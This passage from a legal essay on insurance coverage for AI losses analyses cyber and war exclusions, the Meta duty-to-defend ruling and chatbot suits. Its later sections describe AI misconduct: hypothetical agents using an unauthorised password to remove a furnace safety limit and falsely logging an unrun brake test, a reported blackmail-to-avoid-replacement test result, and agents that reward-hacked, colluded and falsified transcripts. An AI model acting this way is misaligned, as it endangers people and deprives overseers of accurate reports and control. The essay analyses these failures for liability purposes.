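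Steadfast did not have to defend the banks' suit either. The banks' 93-page complaint mentioned electronic data on nearly every page, and Home Depot could point to only one sentence about physical cards. A lawyer who sues over a data breach can hardly avoid mentioning data, but the visitors hurt in the roof collapse could sue without mentioning AI.

The court also considered an argument that businesses now make about AI. Steadfast had later expressly excluded losses of this kind, and Home Depot said this implied that the earlier policy covered them. Thapar called such evidence suspect. Steadfast had described its new wording as "a reinforcement of coverage intent", so each side could use the change to support its own reading.

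This part of the ruling gives insurers only limited help. Thapar could disregard the later wording because he had already found an exclusion that clearly applied, but a policy that doesn't mention AI may have no exclusion that applies to an AI accident.

### Excluding the attack

The 2014 endorsements focused on data that hackers stole. Trischan's *Cyber and Data* describes a case where data is not the main concern. An electrician working in a medical office damages the data in a computer that controls equipment, and a patient is hurt. ISO's standard data exclusion makes an exception for bodily injury, so the electrician is still covered for the injury unless the insurer has deleted that exception by endorsement.

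The other example is a 2021 incident at a water treatment plant near Tampa, Florida, where someone raised the amount of lye going into the water to a dangerous level and an employee noticed in time. In 2023 ISO introduced an exclusion, CG 40 35, for injuries arising from a "cyber incident", which includes unauthorised access to a computer system, malicious code and denial-of-service attacks. It would remove coverage for anyone poisoned in an attack like the one near Tampa. Karg (2026) explains in *In a Shifting Digital-Risk Landscape, Is Your GL Policy Leaving You Exposed?* that the exclusion depends on the cause of the loss instead of the type of information lost, and reports that most insurers have adopted this or similar wording.

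The cause can also be hard to establish, as it was at the water plant. The town's former manager said in 2023 that investigators had found no sign of an intruder and that an employee had probably changed the setting by mistake. If so, ISO's exclusion would not have applied, because an employee's mistake is neither unauthorised access nor malicious code.

### A war exclusion meets a computer virus

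The largest disputes concerned property insurance, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own property. Attackers hacked the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program and hid malicious software called NotPetya in the program's routine updates. NotPetya spread on June 27, 2017, scrambling the files on each machine and displaying a ransom demand. At the drug company Merck, it reached about 10,000 machines within ninety seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck put its losses at more than $1.4 billion, according to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*.

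Merck had "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of physical loss that they do not exclude. The policies defined physical loss to include the corruption of computer data and programs, so they were not really silent on cyber risk, although people often describe the case as one of silent cyber. To deny the claim, the insurers needed an exclusion, and they chose the one for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind NotPetya.

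The insurers pointed to dictionary definitions of "hostile", such as "unfriendly" and "showing ill will". They argued that the policy excluded any loss that a government caused with a desire to do harm. By the time of the appeal, the dispute was about $699 million of cover, just under 40% of Merck's total.

In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), Judge Currier of the New Jersey Appellate Division rejected the insurers' reading and held that the exclusion required military action. An attack on a company that sold accounting software to other businesses did not qualify, whether or not a government had ordered it, so the courts never had to decide whether Russia was responsible.

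Currier also looked at how earlier courts had applied similar clauses. One had applied a war exclusion when a military flare drifted onto a milk plant near Saigon and set it on fire. Another had refused to apply one when hijackers blew up an airliner. In a First World War case, two merchant ships collided while sailing in a convoy. They would not have been in the convoy without the war, but the court blamed bad navigation and held that the war risk policy did not apply.

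The remaining insurers appealed to the New Jersey Supreme Court but settled with Merck in January 2024, shortly before the hearing, on undisclosed terms. The important ruling in *Merck* is therefore from an intermediate appeals court. The snack company Mondelez had sued Zurich in Illinois over NotPetya losses of more than $100 million, after Zurich relied on a very similar exclusion to deny its claim. That case settled during the trial in October 2022, also on undisclosed terms, and set no precedent.

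An old exclusion can apply to a new method of causing harm if the event still belongs to the category that the exclusion describes. Before *Merck*, New Jersey courts had applied a war exclusion to veterans' claims over the herbicide Agent Orange because the army had used it to fight a war, although the clause did not mention herbicides. In *Home Depot*, the data exclusion applied even though it did not mention theft by copying. The insurers in *Merck*, however, had to change the category itself, from military action to anything unfriendly that a government does. A common reading of *Merck*, that an old exclusion fails when an insurer applies it to a new cause, is therefore too broad.

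The same distinction should help a business whose policy has no AI exclusion if its insurer tries to apply an older exclusion instead. If an AI tool corrupts a customer's files, the data exclusion will probably apply, because the customer has lost data. If an AI tool miscalculates the size of a beam, an insurer that called the mistake "malicious code" would be stretching the term, as Merck's insurers did with "hostile".

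*Merck* helps policyholders much less against an exclusion that names AI. ISO's form describes generative AI directly, so an insurer does not have to argue that an older category includes it.

### Regulators ask insurers to choose

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2017), which supervises insurers in Britain, began reviewing cyber risk in October 2015 and published its expectations in July 2017, eight days after the NotPetya attack. It expected insurers to reduce the cyber losses they covered by accident. They could charge for the risk and cover it openly, exclude it, or set a specific limit on it. In January 2019 the regulator wrote to chief executives again and, according to Reinsurance News' *PRA calls for silent cyber action from Lloyd's, UK insurers* (2019), demanded action plans within six months.

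Lloyd's of London then required every policy in its market to either exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them (Dunn, 2019, *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures*). The rule applied to accidents as well as attacks. It took effect for property policies in January 2020, and for liability policies and reinsurance in later phases. If local law prevented an insurer from changing a policy's wording, the insurer had to treat the policy as covering cyber losses when adding up its exposure.

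The Lloyd's rule required insurers to make clear whether their policies covered cyber risk, but did not require them to exclude it. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Lloyd's cyber coverage clarity requirements* (2020) sorted the association's model clauses into four groups, ranging from full affirmation of cover to full exclusion.

Lloyd's later responded to the problem in *Merck* with a 2022 rule requiring certain policies to exclude state-backed cyberattacks. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that this included attacks unconnected to a war. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) explains that the rule applied to standalone cyber policies, which businesses had bought to replace the cover they were losing elsewhere. The model clauses of January 2023 list a "cyber operation" separately from war (Jenner & Block, *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*). Under wording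 like this, an insurer would no longer have to argue that a virus is warlike, but it would have to prove who sent it, a question the New Jersey courts were able to avoid deciding in *Merck*.

### Is a misbehaving agent an "act" or an "incident"?

The Lloyd's Market Association's *Property Cyber and Data Endorsement* (2019), known as LMA5400, distinguishes a "Cyber Act" from a "Cyber Incident", a distinction that could matter a great deal for AI agents. It excludes losses from both. A cyber act is an "unauthorised, malicious or criminal act" involving a computer system. A cyber incident is an error or omission in using a computer system, or a failure of the system to work.

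The clause then restores some cover. If a cyber incident leads directly to a fire or explosion, the policy pays for the physical damage unless the incident was connected with a cyber act. BMS's *London Market Cyber Exclusions* (2020) notes that the older London clauses had kept cover for fires and explosions caused by a computer virus, even a malicious one. BMS gives the example of a German steel mill where attackers took over the control systems and the operators lost control of a blast furnace. LMA5400 would not cover a fire caused this way.

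Suppose a steel mill lets an AI agent run its furnace, and the mill's property policy includes LMA5400 but no AI exclusion. The agent misreads a sensor, turns up the heat using controls the mill gave it, and starts a fire. This looks like an error in operating a computer system, which is a cyber incident, so the policy pays for the fire damage.

Suppose instead that the agent's task is to raise output, and a safety limit stops it from heating the furnace further. It finds an engineer's password in a shared folder, uses it to remove the limit, and starts the same fire. Nobody was malicious, and the mill installed the agent itself. But the clause joins the words "unauthorised", "malicious" and "criminal" with "or", so an unauthorised act is enough. It also does not require that a person commit the act. Under the literal wording, the agent has committed a cyber act and the mill loses its fire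 cover.

The mill could reasonably reply that "malicious" and "criminal" describe human wrongdoers, and that a court could read "unauthorised" in light of those words, as Judge Saylor did with "other property" in the estate agency's policy. An agent that goes too far in doing its assigned job might then be closer to a faulty machine than to a burglar. The insurer still seems to have the better argument, because a clause aimed only at wrongdoers would hardly need a separate word for acts without permission.

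The outcome may depend on the mill's records. If its instructions to the agent were vague, the insurer may struggle to prove that anything the agent did was unauthorised. Careful limits on what the agent could do would have given the insurer better evidence, which unfortunately gives mills a reason to leave their instructions vague.

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions or malfunctioning in any obvious way. If the mill told it only to maximise output, it might run the furnace dangerously hot and start a fire. The insurer could call the incomplete instruction an "omission" by the mill's staff. The fire would then count as the result of a cyber incident, and the mill would keep its cover.

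Two other clauses divide these cases differently. The *Marine Cyber Endorsement*, or LMA5403, excludes the use of a computer "as a means for inflicting harm" and otherwise leaves the policy's cover unchanged. ISO's CG 40 35 applies to liability claims, such as one by another firm's worker who is burned in the fire. ISO's term "cyber incident" mostly covers events that would be cyber acts under the London property clause.

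The table gives the more likely result under each clause. For the marine clause, the agent controls a ship's engine instead of a furnace.

| What the agent does | LMA5400 (property) | LMA5403 (marine) | ISO CG 40 35 (liability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads a sensor while using controls it was given | Fire covered | Cover unaffected | Exclusion does not apply |
| Uses a password it was not given to remove a safety limit | Fire probably excluded | Cover probably unaffected | Exclusion probably applies |
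| Follows an outsider's hidden instruction to cause damage | Fire excluded | Loss excluded | Exclusion probably applies |

The marine clause is the most favorable to the policyholder in the password case because it depends on purpose. Its phrase "as a means for" suggests that somebody wanted the harm to happen, but the agent removed the limit to raise output, and the damage was a side effect. An insurer might still argue that the agent "used" the system to cause harm.

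Insurers drafted all three clauses with human intruders and ordinary malfunctions in mind, but may still rely on them for AI losses, especially if they doubt that their AI exclusions work. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) quotes a senior London underwriter who thinks the American endorsements do not effectively apply to agents. ISO's definition probably includes an agent built on a language model, but an insurer that shares the underwriter's doubt would have reason to cite its cyber exclusion as well.

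### How close is the comparison with AI?

*ISO Makes AI Excludable*, from the newsletter insuranceintel (2026), argues that insurers fixed silent cyber after suffering losses but are fixing silent AI beforehand. This is broadly right, although the British regulator started work on cyber before NotPetya. In June 2026 Insurance Insider reported that data on AI liability losses had barely begun to appear and that there had been no AI equivalent of NotPetya. Its sources expected AI losses to build up gradually.

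Acting early gives insurers an advantage in court. The trial judge in *Merck* criticised the insurers because they knew cyberattacks were becoming common but "did nothing to change the language" of the war exclusion. The appeals court quoted this criticism, though it based its decision on the text and history of the clause. An insurer that has attached CG 40 47 can't be criticised in the same way.

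*Home Depot* would not necessarily protect an insurer that has left its 2026 policies silent on AI. The retailer in that case relied on wording that its insurer added after the loss, whereas ISO's AI forms have been available since January 2026.

Insurers have acted earlier on AI than they did on cyber risk, so they have had less experience to guide their drafting. ISO's cyber exclusion, written after years of claims, lists particular events such as unauthorised access, but its AI exclusion applies to a whole technology. A cyber exclusion drafted the same way would have removed cover for all injury "arising out of" computers, and few businesses would have accepted it.

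Many people in the market also think AI will be harder to separate from the rest of a business than cyber risk. Bill Pieroni of DXC, a technology company that serves insurers, told Insurance Insider that silent AI would be "much more profound" because insurers could "wall off" cyber. A ransomware attack is a distinct event, while AI output becomes part of a company's own advice, hiring and promises. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, much as if an employee had said it.

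The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. LMA5400 excludes losses from any error in using any computer, including a phone or a microcontroller, and nearly every business depends on those. London's property insurers therefore excluded a large part of ordinary operations, rather than a clearly separate cyber risk, and then restored cover for certain fires and explosions. Pieroni's point applies better to American liability policies, where the cyber exclusion is limited to attacks and similar intrusions.

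The comparison between cyber and AI is weakest on replacement cover, the insurance available for risks that standard policies exclude. By 2014, ISO had offered a separate form for online risks for almost ten years. Moulder (2016), in *Cyber underwriting risk*, described cyber insurance as a "key growth area" even before the regulator acted. Instead of CG 40 35, insurers can also attach endorsements to the liability policy that restore limited cover for injuries from a cyber incident. Standalone cyber insurance now brings in more than $15 billion a year in premiums, whereas Pieroni projects $1 billion for standalone AI insurance by 2029.

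Even after the market for separate cyber insurance matured, it left some losses uncovered. Home Depot had more than $100 million of cyber insurance, but its losses exceeded that cover by about $70 million. BMS found that some policies sold to replace the cover removed by the London clauses excluded accidental failures and lost data. A business that loses AI cover today has fewer replacement policies to choose from than cyber insurance buyers had, and few claims have been made on those policies so far.

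No one has forced insurers to make the choice about AI that Lloyd's forced them to make about cyber risk. David Powell of the Lloyd's Market Association told Insurance Insider the association was "waiting for an instruction" from the market before drafting AI clauses. In the United States, sources said they did not often see insurers use the exclusions they had filed, partly because insurers were competing hard for liability business.

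## Can harm from a deliberately designed system be an accident?

Insurers do not always attach the exclusions they file, so many businesses will keep liability policies with no AI exclusion. Their insurers can still refuse a claim over AI. A CGL policy pays only for injury or damage that results from an "occurrence", or accident. The standard policy also excludes injury "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". An AI company designs and releases its product on purpose, so an insurer may argue that harm caused by the product is not accidental.

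The accident requirement and the exclusion overlap, but the policyholder has to prove that the harm was an accident, while the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. The exclusion also depends on whether the policyholder expected anyone to get hurt. In some states, the accident requirement mainly concerns the act rather than the injury, so a company can fail it without expecting any harm.

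### The ruling against Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, faces thousands of lawsuits over harm that its platforms allegedly caused to children. Individuals filed about 3,400 of them, alleging addiction, depression and self-harm. School districts and local governments have filed roughly 1,700 more, and 43 states have also sued, to recover what they spent on a mental health crisis among young people. Meta asked its liability insurers to pay for its lawyers. The insurers mostly refused, but agreed to defend some of the individual suits while reserving the right to contest coverage.

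On February 27, 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court held in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* that the insurers had no duty to defend Meta. Both sides agreed that California law determined what counts as an accident. Under that law, Rennie asked whether the complaints against Meta alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. If they did not, he asked whether they described some "additional, unexpected, independent, and unforeseen happening" that might have produced the harm.

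Meta lost on the first point because the complaints alleged that it had built its platforms to keep children using them for longer. Meta argued that many plaintiffs accused it only of negligence, because they said it "should have known" of the danger. Rennie considered the alleged conduct rather than the label. He relied on cases such as one from 2022, in which a homeowner hired contractors to cut down trees on land that she wrongly thought was hers. She did not mean to damage a neighbour's property, but the contractors had done what she asked, so there was no accident. Meta would have needed the complaints to allege something inadvertent, comparable to a contractor dropping a chainsaw.

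Rennie admitted in a footnote that the California cases are in tension, because courts call the policyholder's subjective intent irrelevant yet keep asking about the purpose of its conduct. He reconciled the cases by treating purpose as an undeniable, high-level motive, such as selling guns or cutting trees. But nearly everything a company does is deliberate when described that generally.

On the second point, Meta argued that it had not foreseen the injuries and that other people had posted the harmful content. Rennie compared Meta to a drug distributor that had flooded the market with opioids. Doctors prescribed those pills and pharmacists dispensed them, but a federal appeals court still found addiction foreseeable. He also cited a builder that laid carpet tiles even though it knew the floor gave off moisture. The builder had underestimated the danger, but the damage was a known risk,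 so it was not an accident.

Meta's best precedent was *Ledesma* (2018), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employee's sexual assault of a child could be an accident from his employer's point of view, even though the employer, a construction company, had chosen to hire him. Rennie distinguished the case because Meta's platforms existed to deliver other people's content, whereas the employee's crime did not serve the construction company's business.

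Recamara (2026) explains in *Meta's insurers already won't defend it* that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but generally not from claims about how the product works. The plaintiffs attacked the product's design to get around the statute, which also helped free Meta's insurers from having to defend the company. The same theory underlies a trial that began in August 2026, in which 30 states sought more than $1 trillion from Meta. Recamara says the theory gives insurers grounds to invoke exclusions for intentional acts. That may be right, but Rennie did not rule on any of the exclusions.

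In March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. According to Insurance Business' *Meta, Google hammered by huge new court case*, the jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm and YouTube for the rest. Meta asked Rennie to reconsider, arguing the verdict showed that a jury could find its conduct accidental.

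The judge refused to rehear Meta's arguments on May 13, in the Delaware Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026). A company can be liable for negligence, he wrote, even if the harm was not an accident in the insurance sense. The jury had also heard evidence, whereas he could consider only the allegations and what the insurers had known when Meta first asked for a defence. But he entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal. Meta appealed on June 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026), and the case appears to be pending before the Delaware Supreme Court.

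### Intending the design without intending the harm

Policyholder lawyers object that Meta built its platforms deliberately but did not mean to hurt anyone. Malone and O'Neill call unintended results "the core of insurance" and warn that an insurer could describe any side effect of a successful product as the foreseeable outcome of a business plan. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* (2026) adds that most courts accept a deliberate act as an occurrence if the policyholder neither expected nor intended the result. The law firm sees no clear reason to treat software design differently from any other kind of design.

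That comparison is hard to answer. A ladder manufacturer deliberately chooses how thick to make the rungs, may make them thinner to save money, and buys insurance in case that choice turns out badly. In 1959 the California Supreme Court treated the failure of defective aluminium doors as an accident, although the supplier had intended to sell the doors. Meta cited this decision. Rennie doesn't discuss it in his analysis, but he says a 2009 ruling by the same court means that unintended harm alone no longer makes an event an accident. However, *Ledesma* is more recent, and the employer in that case had also acted deliberately.

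One can defend the result against Meta on narrower grounds. The doors failed to work as the supplier intended, whereas Meta's platforms, if the complaints are right, worked as Meta intended and harmed children by getting them to spend more time on them. If courts distinguished products that malfunction from products that work as planned, most product claims would still count as accidents under Rennie's reasoning. Rennie did not draw that distinction himself, but Malone and O'Neill think the ruling may be confined to products built to maximise engagement, which would be a sensible limit.

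The appeal court may not be sympathetic to Meta. In Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026), Tae Andrews, a policyholder lawyer, said Delaware's courts had been "hollowing out" the duty to defend. He pointed to a 2022 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that Chubb did not have to defend the pharmacy chain Rite Aid against Ohio counties' opioid suits. That case was decided on a different point, since the counties wanted compensation only for economic losses.

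Google, which owns YouTube, has a similar dispute with its insurers but will argue it in California. Santiago (2026), in *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California*, reports that a Delaware court put AIG's suit on hold because Google had sued in California 16 days earlier. Meta's insurers had sued about two months before Meta did, so Rennie required Meta to show "overwhelming hardship" before he would give up the case. A Travelers company had already dropped its Delaware suit against Google in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Travelers Dismisses Insurance Suit Over YouTube Addiction Claims* (2026). Law360's *Google's Calif. Forum Win Sets Stage For MDL Coverage Fight* notes that Google has also avoided the judge who ruled against Meta. If California law governs Google's policies too, California judges may soon say whether Rennie read that law correctly.

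### The suits over ChatGPT

The choice between these readings matters in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy filed in San Francisco in August 2025, after he died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months and helped him plan his death. They blame features that made the product hard to stop using, such as its memory of past conversations and its tendency to agree with the user, and they sue for negligence and for a defective product.

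OpenAI's insurance arrangements are mostly private, and large developers may carry much of this risk themselves. But suppose OpenAI has an ordinary CGL policy with no AI exclusion and asks its insurer to defend it.

Under Rennie's approach, OpenAI's claim to coverage starts out weak, because the parents' complaint strongly helps an insurer by calling the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". In October 2025 the parents amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide. If they can prove this, they may win more from OpenAI, but its insurers become less likely to pay. A California statute also bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's wilful acts, regardless of the policy's terms.

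OpenAI has one argument that Meta lacked. It trained ChatGPT to direct suicidal users to crisis helplines, and says the chatbot urged the boy more than 100 times to seek help. It also acknowledged in August 2025 that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the training stopped working partway through, something happened that nobody had designed, and the chatbot would be more like the defective doors than like Meta's feed.

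The parents expressly deny that the death was a glitch. A policyholder's denial doesn't change what the complaint alleges, even if OpenAI's explanation in its court filing, which includes the boy's "unforeseeable use" of the product, sounds like an accident. California lets a policyholder rely on facts outside the complaint, but only, as Rennie reads the law, on facts that the insurer knew when the policyholder first asked for a defence. It would therefore help OpenAI to send evidence of a malfunction with its first request. It might be reluctant to, because the parents could use the same evidence to prove that the product was defective.

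In a state that asks whether the policyholder expected or intended the injury, OpenAI has a much better claim to a defence. Nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted a user to die, so the insurer would have to argue that the company expected deaths. Meta cited a California asbestos case that makes this difficult. According to Meta, the court distinguished knowing generally that a product may cause harm from knowing that harm is practically certain. Rennie did not adopt the distinction, but an insurer elsewhere would probably have to address it.

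*Gavalas v. Google*, the suit over Gemini, raises the same questions. If the CGL insurer wins, the developer's other policies may not cover the claim either. Technology E&O policies often exclude bodily injury, and Barnes & Thornburg notes that they typically define it to include emotional distress. Media liability policies are more likely to cover emotional harm, but they usually require a wrongful act of publishing, and their insurers generally deny claims over a product's design.

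### Whose intent counts when a model deceives?

So far the deliberate conduct has been a company's, but a model can also mislead people in ways that look deliberate, for example by reporting work it has not done. Suppose a lift maintenance firm uses an AI agent to run remote brake tests and keep the inspection log. The agent skips a test, records a pass, and repeats the false result when a supervisor asks about it. The brake fails and a passenger breaks a leg. The firm has a CGL policy with no AI exclusion, and its insurer argues that the false entry was deliberate.

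The exclusion for expected or intended injury applies from the standpoint of "the insured". The standard policy limits who can be an insured to a list of people and organisations. The agent isn't on that list, so a court need not decide whether software can intend anything. *Ledesma* supports the firm's position even if the agent is seen as a kind of employee, because the court looked at the assault from the employer's point of view. A false log entry can be just as unexpected to the firm as the assault was to the employer.

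The insurer has a better argument if it does not rely on the agent's intentions. An agent is less independent of the firm than an employee is, because its behaviour comes from its training and instructions. If the firm told the agent to keep a log with no gaps, the insurer could call a false entry the foreseeable result, much as Rennie called harmful posts the result of Meta's design. The firm should still win, because it wanted working brakes, and a false pass defeated that purpose.

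The agent's records could complicate this. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the firm's files might contain a line noting that the test never ran. The law usually treats what employees learn at work as known to the company, but that rule developed for people, and it is unclear whether a court would extend it to software. If nobody read that line, it seems better evidence that the firm was careless than that it expected an injury.

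### What the developer knew before release

The injured passenger may also sue the company that trained the model, whose insurance coverage could depend on its own safety tests. Developers often publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its behavior in tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, reported that in 84% of runs of one fictional scenario, the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, estimated that about 2.1% of its reasoning model's responses were deceptive in a sample resembling ordinary use, down from 4.8% for an earlier model.

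Suppose the lift agent's developer had published a similar figure for false claims that work was finished. Its insurer would compare the developer to the builder with the carpet tiles, who knew about the moisture and went ahead, because the developer had measured the problem and released the model anyway.

The developer can answer that the exclusion requires an expected *injury*, while the card describes a behaviour. Blackmail in an invented office is very weak evidence about lifts. A 2.1% rate of deception in ordinary use is more relevant, but most false statements injure nobody. A known rate also does not make each injury expected. If predictability across many customers defeated coverage, large companies could insure very little. A delivery company with a thousand vans can predict roughly how many will crash in a year, and insurers still cover the crashes.

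This answer weakens as the developer's knowledge becomes more specific. If the developer had already heard that agents were skipping brake tests and passengers were getting hurt, and kept selling the same model to lift firms, its insurer could plausibly argue that another injury was practically certain.

OpenAI's disclosures about ChatGPT fall between a general warning and knowledge of that kind. Its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model in the *Raine* case, warned that users might come to rely on it emotionally. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped, and it came too late to prove what OpenAI expected before the boy's death in April. It would be more useful to an insurer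 in a suit over a later death.

The developer acquires this knowledge by testing, whether or not it publishes the results. But publication can affect the duty to defend, because a plaintiff's lawyer can copy the figures from a public card into the complaint, and the insurer can then rely on the complaint to refuse a defence. A candid developer could lose its defence sooner than a secretive one that knew just as much. However, if the insurer asked about known problems before selling the policy and the developer hid them, the insurer may try to cancel the policy.

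A developer would gain little under Rennie's approach by not testing at all. Rennie read the allegation that Meta "should have known" as describing a foreseeable risk, so ignorance would not have made the design an accident. Ignorance could help more in a state where coverage depends on what the policyholder actually expected, which gives developers an unfortunate incentive not to test. However, the injured passenger would then argue that the failure to test was negligent.

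A published card can also affect the developer's customers. The lift firm's insurer might argue that the firm knew the risk too, because it had read the warning about false reports. If the firm had responded by having a technician check a sample of the agent's entries, that would be good evidence that it expected the brakes to work.

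## Do the exclusions distinguish the failures that alignment researchers worry about?

Suppose the lift maintenance firm's CGL policy does contain ISO's main AI exclusion, CG 40 47. The firm's agent still skips a brake test and records a pass, and a passenger breaks a leg. To refuse the claim, the insurer has to show that the agent counts as generative AI and that the injury arose out of it, but it doesn't have to find out why the agent recorded the pass.

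Researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, would start with that question. The false record might come from a mix-up between two lifts, a dishonest technician, or a model that had learned to hide skipped work. The firm could prevent mix-ups with better labels and dismiss a dishonest technician, but it would have a reason to stop using a model that hid skipped work.

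### Six kinds of failure

A factual error is a false output that comes from poor information or poor reasoning and serves no goal. In 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable because its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had falsely linked two publishers to fraud. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a search in February 2026 produced much the same claims after the publishers had sent Google a legal warning. Google argued that users could check the links. The court rejected this and called the overview a "self-contained statement", as Connor reported for the German broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

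In the United States, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed in July to get a similar case dismissed. Either CG 40 47 or the narrower CG 40 48 could exclude such a defamation claim. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit over bodily injury, which only CG 40 47 could exclude. ISO's forms therefore classify false statements by the resulting injury, even if the model made the same sort of mistake each time.

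In misuse, a person has the harmful aim. For example, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. The agent did roughly what the criminal wanted.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing the task it is meant to measure. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined a large case from July 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had given thousands of agents hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that their main purpose was to learn how the automated scorer worked.

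The same incident included deception of overseers, in which a system misleads the people checking its work about what it has done. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were apparently trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had never set up. One incident can therefore include two of these failures, and the deception may be a means to the other.

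Goal misgeneralisation is harder to recognise, because the system remains competent. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the classic example, from a video game called CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles skilfully but ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin.

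The clearest examples still come from games and simulations. The goal generalisation paper describes agents trained in more than 100 ways, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. It also presents a method for predicting the agents' behaviour from their training, and the predictions fitted the results well. This is encouraging for developers, but a lift firm that rents a commercial model would not usually know enough about how the model was trained to use such a method.

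The last failure is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile or otherwise alarming answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples made clear that the user wanted insecure code for a class on security.

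A harmless failure of this kind reached the public in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun mentioning goblins and gremlins. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in responses that did not use the personality.

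### One false record, six explanations

Any of these failures could lead to the false brake record. The table assumes that the lift firm's agent contains a language model and that the court reads "arising out of" broadly. Berkley's printed form, PC 51380, does not amend general liability policies, so its column instead concerns a suit by investors against the firm's directors after the accident.

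| Failure | How it could produce the false record | Passenger's claim, with ISO's CG 40 47 | Investors' claim, with Berkley's PC 51380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The agent confuses two lifts with similar names | Excluded | Excluded |
| Misuse by a person | A technician tells the agent to record a pass so that he can go home | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| Reward hacking | Training rewarded complete logs, and a pass completes the log | Excluded | Excluded |
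| Goal misgeneralisation | Every brake in training passed, so the agent learned to end each visit by recording a pass | Excluded | Excluded |
| Deception of overseers | The agent skips the test and hides this from the supervisor | Excluded | Excluded |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | The firm trained the agent to write misleading sales letters, and its safety reports became misleading too | Excluded | Excluded |

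The one doubtful entry depends on the link between the AI and the injury. If the technician would have typed the false entry himself, the passenger would have been hurt even without the agent, and the firm could argue that the agent was not a but-for cause. Berkley's wording leaves less room for this argument because it excludes claims over the use of AI "by any person".

ISO's definition can also treat identical failures differently. Suppose a motor controller that creates no text, images or code learned the wrong goal, much as the CoinRun agents did, and released a brake too early. The exclusion might not apply, although it would if a language model had learned the same goal.

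The failures in Berkley's list of examples are failures by people, such as not detecting AI-made content or not containing a system. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state has accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. If investors made similar accusations against directors whose policy contained Berkley's form, the exclusion would probably apply to both accusations, whether or not the investors alleged that a model had hacked its reward or deceived its testers.

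Insurers can write clauses that depend on how a system failed. The London property clause LMA5400, for instance, separates unauthorised acts from errors. The AI exclusions do not make that kind of distinction.

### The case for ignoring the reason

A narrower exclusion would require a court to decide which failure had occurred. Suppose CG 40 47 excluded only harm from "deceptive" AI. The lift firm would argue that its agent had confused two lifts, and the insurer would argue that the agent had concealed a skipped test, but the log entry would look the same in both cases.

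Studying the agent's earlier behaviour might not show which goal it had. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that two different goals can produce indistinguishable behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. An agent that aims to find bad brakes and one that aims to fill in the log will act alike as long as every test runs smoothly, so either could produce years of good records.

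Experts can look more closely, but this takes considerable resources. For METR's investigation, three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts and roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They had so much material that they relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse it. They also had OpenAI's cooperation, which an insurer disputing a claim for a broken leg might not get. Even the developer can be slow to find a cause. OpenAI first saw the goblin pattern clearly in November 2025 but did not trace it to the Nerdy training until months later, when it had already begun training another model.

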